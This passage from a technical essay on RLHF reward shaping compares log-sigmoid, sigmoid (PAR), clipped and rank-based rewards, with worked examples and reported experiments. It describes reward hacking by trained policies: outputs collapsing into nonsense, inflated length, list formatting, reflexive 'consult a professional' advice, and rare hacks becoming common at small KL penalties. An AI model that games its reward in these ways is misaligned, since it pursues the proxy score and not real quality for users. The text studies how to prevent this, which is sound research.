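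The conversion also shrinks the errors that the logistic loss tolerates at large margins. Suppose again that A and A′ are equally good, each 5 units better than a poor answer C, and that training overrates A by one unit. With raw scores and beta = 0.1, the policy's odds of producing A rather than A′ rise by a factor of 22,000. With a sigmoid reward that uses C as the reference, they rise by only 4%. But if A′ is the reference, both answers lie on the steep part of the curve and the odds rise tenfold. The protection therefore depends on how far the answers score above the reference.

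### The log-sigmoid reward of 2024

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid reward from a definition of what alignment should achieve. Suppose every answer is either good or not, and the developer wants to sample from the reference policy's good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y). An exponent makes the strength adjustable:

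π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/beta).

This is the KL-penalized solution for the reward u = log P(good | x, y). If "good" means that an annotator would prefer the answer to the reference, the Bradley–Terry model gives u = log σ(z).

The transformation matters most for answers that almost always win. Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. At beta = 1, raw scores multiply the policy's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by about 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such answers apart, so the raw scores would change the policy a lot based on a noisy distinction.

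They tested the method with reward models of 220 million parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a small PaLM 2 policy. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores among the initial policy's answers to the prompt. After PPO, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence, according to two judges. One judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and could share some of their errors, but the other, a prompted PaLM 2 model, was not trained on that data.

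The policies also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting helpful answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. At similar KL divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores.

Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts, because it shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount, and that shift cancels out in the KL-penalized solution. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score made results worse. The threshold is then fixed at zero, which can be far too low for some prompts and far too high for others.

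The transformation also helps when a developer wants answers that are both helpful and harmless. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of beating its reference on each quality, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their log-odds have the same sum, so adding raw scores treats the answers as equally good. Adding log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. This product is the probability that an answer beats its reference on both qualities, provided the two judgments are independent for a given answer.

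In the experiments, the sum of transformed rewards outperformed the best weighted sum of raw rewards under both PPO and best-of-n with up to 191 samples. The advantage appeared even at low KL divergence, where reward hacking was rare, so the new way of combining the rewards accounted for much of it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, object that the method heavily penalizes a poor result on any one quality. Whether that is a defect depends on the application, since an otherwise excellent answer may deserve rejection for failing on harmlessness but perhaps not for failing on style.

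### A sigmoid reward with a fixed range

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that a reshaped reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses σ(z), averaged over up to ten reference answers from the initial policy. A policy starts with scores close to the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest.

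The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table shows results after one pass over the prompts. Win rates are corrected for length and measured against the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
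|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped around a running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained on the raw score learned to write nonsense. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung together technical and cosmic vocabulary. Adding an L2 penalty during reward-model training did not prevent the collapse, and that method also ended with a win rate of 0%.

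Clipping may have failed, despite bounding rewards in line with the first principle, because the bounds could move. This version kept scores within one standard deviation of their running mean, so the permitted range could rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that lowering a fixed ceiling reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate, much as a stronger KL penalty did. Keeping the ceiling fixed thus appears to matter more than just bounding the reward at any given moment.

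The log-sigmoid reward also did worse here than in the 2024 experiments. Its reference was higher than PAR's, so it flattened out later, and unlike PAR it has no lower bound. The comparison changes both features at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Several tests support the second principle. Subtracting a reference score consistently improved results for the sigmoid and similar curves, and one reference answer worked about as well as ten. A sigmoid that was steeper and shifted to the right gave the policy little reward for its first improvements, then levelled off abruptly, and reward hacking followed.

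PAR's success probably comes from its effect on the training process. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards made its predictions unstable. The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation because its strength was only 0.005. In the exact solution at that setting, raising an answer's win probability from 0.90 to 0.99 would multiply the answer's odds by about 66 million, even with a sigmoid reward.

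Their theorem offers little support for this explanation. It bounds the variance of the total future reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the paper's value of γ = 0.999, the bound is a million. A simpler argument is stronger: the sigmoid reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. (The KL penalty on each token adds some variance of its own.)

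Results with other algorithms fit the explanation better. Advantage actor–critic (A2C) also trains a critic. On Anthropic's dialogue data with Gemma2-2B, its win rate fell to 40% using raw scores but stayed near 74% using PAR. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic, and PAR had a smaller effect there. With Llama 3.1 8B, raw scores ended at 52% and PAR at 62%, both below the 74% that DPO reached. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores ended slightly higher than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

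GRPO also undoes much of the flattening because it standardizes the rewards within each group of answers, as the optimizer in the video experiments does. If four answers score 5 above the reference and a fifth scores 8 above it, the sigmoid reduces the gap from 3 to 0.006, but the fifth answer's standardized reward is 2 with or without the sigmoid.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that developers can stop training at any point over a longer period and still get a good policy. When they doubled the length of training, the win rates of the two strongest rivals declined, while PAR's stayed high. This can be useful to a developer who has no reliable judge of true quality.

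### What an increasing transformation cannot repair

All the smooth curves above preserve the order of answers to a prompt. Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with its rank C, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Any strictly increasing function of the scores leaves C unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same answer with raw, log-sigmoid or sigmoid scores. Clipping can change the selection only by creating ties. When several rewards are added together, however, transforming each score first can change the order of the totals.

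The transformation does change a KL-penalized policy. Using C as the reward gives IPO's objective. Using log C multiplies each response's probability by C^(1/beta). When beta = 1/(n − 1), this factor matches best-of-n's weight of n·C^(n−1), up to a constant.

Bounding the reward doesn't make optimization safe if the reward ranks answers in the wrong order. The earlier proxy that gave its top scores to the worst 1% of answers already had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its win rate still fell to 0.37 at beta = 0.01. A bound limits how much the policy can favor an answer that is ranked too high, and that limit depends on beta.

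Suppose an honest answer scores 3 above the reference and a reward hack scores 8 above it. The reference policy produces the honest answer once in ten attempts and the hack once in a million. With raw scores and beta = 0.1, training multiplies the hack's odds against the honest answer by 5 × 10^21, and the trained policy almost always produces the hack. If the scores are passed through a sigmoid, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6, so the hack stays rare. That factor grows to 111 at beta = 0.01 and about 12,300 at beta = 0.005, where the trained policy produces one hack for every eight honest answers. A bound rules out the enormous rewards behind catastrophic Goodhart, but a small enough beta can still make a rare hack common.

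If the answer that scores 8 is excellent instead of a hack, the sigmoid limits its reward just as strongly. Raising the reference by 3 points would help, since the odds of the excellent answer would then rise by a factor of 139 at beta = 0.1. But the odds of a hack with the same score would rise equally, because any function of the score alone gives both answers the same reward.

Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. This is a reason to flatten the reward above 0.8, but the sigmoid does so only partly. Raising a win probability from 0.8 to 1 still adds two-thirds as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. A reward model that is less reliable above 0.8 may also fail to identify the best answers, and strong optimization depends most on accuracy in that range.

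Ranks have a similar problem. Balashankar and colleagues estimate them by comparing each answer with 100 samples from the reference policy. Every answer that outscores all 100 gets a rank of 1, so the answers that a well-trained policy would produce most often all get the same reward. Even so, PPO with rank rewards had higher win rates than IPO or PPO with raw scores on helpfulness and harmlessness, and did about as well as the best competing methods on summarization.

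Balashankar and colleagues also found that the reward should not always level off. If the policy will be used with best-of-n, only one of the n samples needs to be good, so the training reward should emphasize the top of the range. For best-of-4, they used exp(10·C), which is about 150 times as steep at the top rank as at the median. This raised the best-of-4 win rate over the strongest alternative by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. Against an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst answer, a curve that flattens toward the top worked better, with gains of up to 5%. A larger language model scored these tests, so a steep reward might do worse than measured if that judge shared the reward model's errors.

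### Learning first and applying priorities afterward

Reshaping scores after training follows a more general strategy of first learning accurate probabilities and then adjusting them for a particular decision. The alternative is to build that decision's priorities into the training loss, for example by giving more weight to the mistakes that matter most.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two strategies on image classification. In one task, missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. They trained one network with a loss weighted 99 to 1 and another with the ordinary logarithmic loss. They then adjusted the second network's predicted probability q to

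99q / (99q + 1 − q).

Across five runs, the adjusted predictions had an average weighted loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the network trained on that loss. Adjusting after training also gave an average loss 1.4% to 27% lower in the six other tests. The final classifications improved less, and in two tests they did not improve.

This is probably because the weighted loss does little to train the network to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. By the formula, the best report with these weights is 0.917 when the true probability is 0.1 and 0.999 when it is 0.9, so the two are hard to distinguish. The adjustment is an increasing function of q and can't improve the order of the cases, so the gain must come from what the unweighted network learned.

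*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans) generalizes the argument. In its model, more informative predictions are harder to learn, and training balances that difficulty against the reduction in loss. If building priorities into the loss lowers the benefit of better information, the network's predictions move closer to the average. Suppose accurate predictions would be 0.2 or 0.8, and a user should act above 0.7. If weighted training produces 0.35 and 0.65 instead, the user never acts, and adjusting later for the user's true priorities would not change that. Gans proves that, under the theorem's assumptions, training without priorities and applying them afterward is at least as good for every user, whatever their priorities.

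The theorem assumes that weighting lowers the benefit of information at every probability, but whether it does depends on how the weights are scaled. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 and an average of 1, the incentive to separate cases near q = 0.5 falls to 4% of its unweighted value. Below q = 0.01, the incentive exceeds its unweighted value, rising to nearly double. The theorem then no longer applies, and weighted training could do better if the important distinctions are among very rare events. The theorem also assumes that one set of learned predictions is always more informative than the other, but in practice each may be better at different distinctions.

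Using the same framework, Gans shows that if learning is equally difficult under both losses, the logarithmic loss produces more informative predictions than (1 − q)², where q is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. This favors logistic training followed by a sigmoid over training with the squared loss. But the result also depends on scale. The squared margin loss (z − 1)² is four times as large as (1 − q)², so it provides a stronger incentive than the logistic loss for preference probabilities between about 15% and 85%, and a weaker one outside that range.

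Learning first can also fail because people don't use probabilities well. Gans cites radiologists who overrode accurate AI predictions with worse judgments of their own. In such cases, a simpler output with the priorities built in may lead to better decisions, even though it contains less information. This problem matters less for a reward model, because a program applies the sigmoid without such mistakes.

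However, training a policy on a reward model's scores fixes the priorities again. A developer can change the reference or the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining the reward model, but must still retrain the policy. Gans proves that if priorities vary between uses and beta is small, choosing the best answer for each use beats a policy trained for one set of priorities. The proof assumes that choosing among all possible answers takes no time or compute. But if the reference policy writes the best answer once in a thousand attempts, best-of-8 has less than a 1% chance of sampling it.
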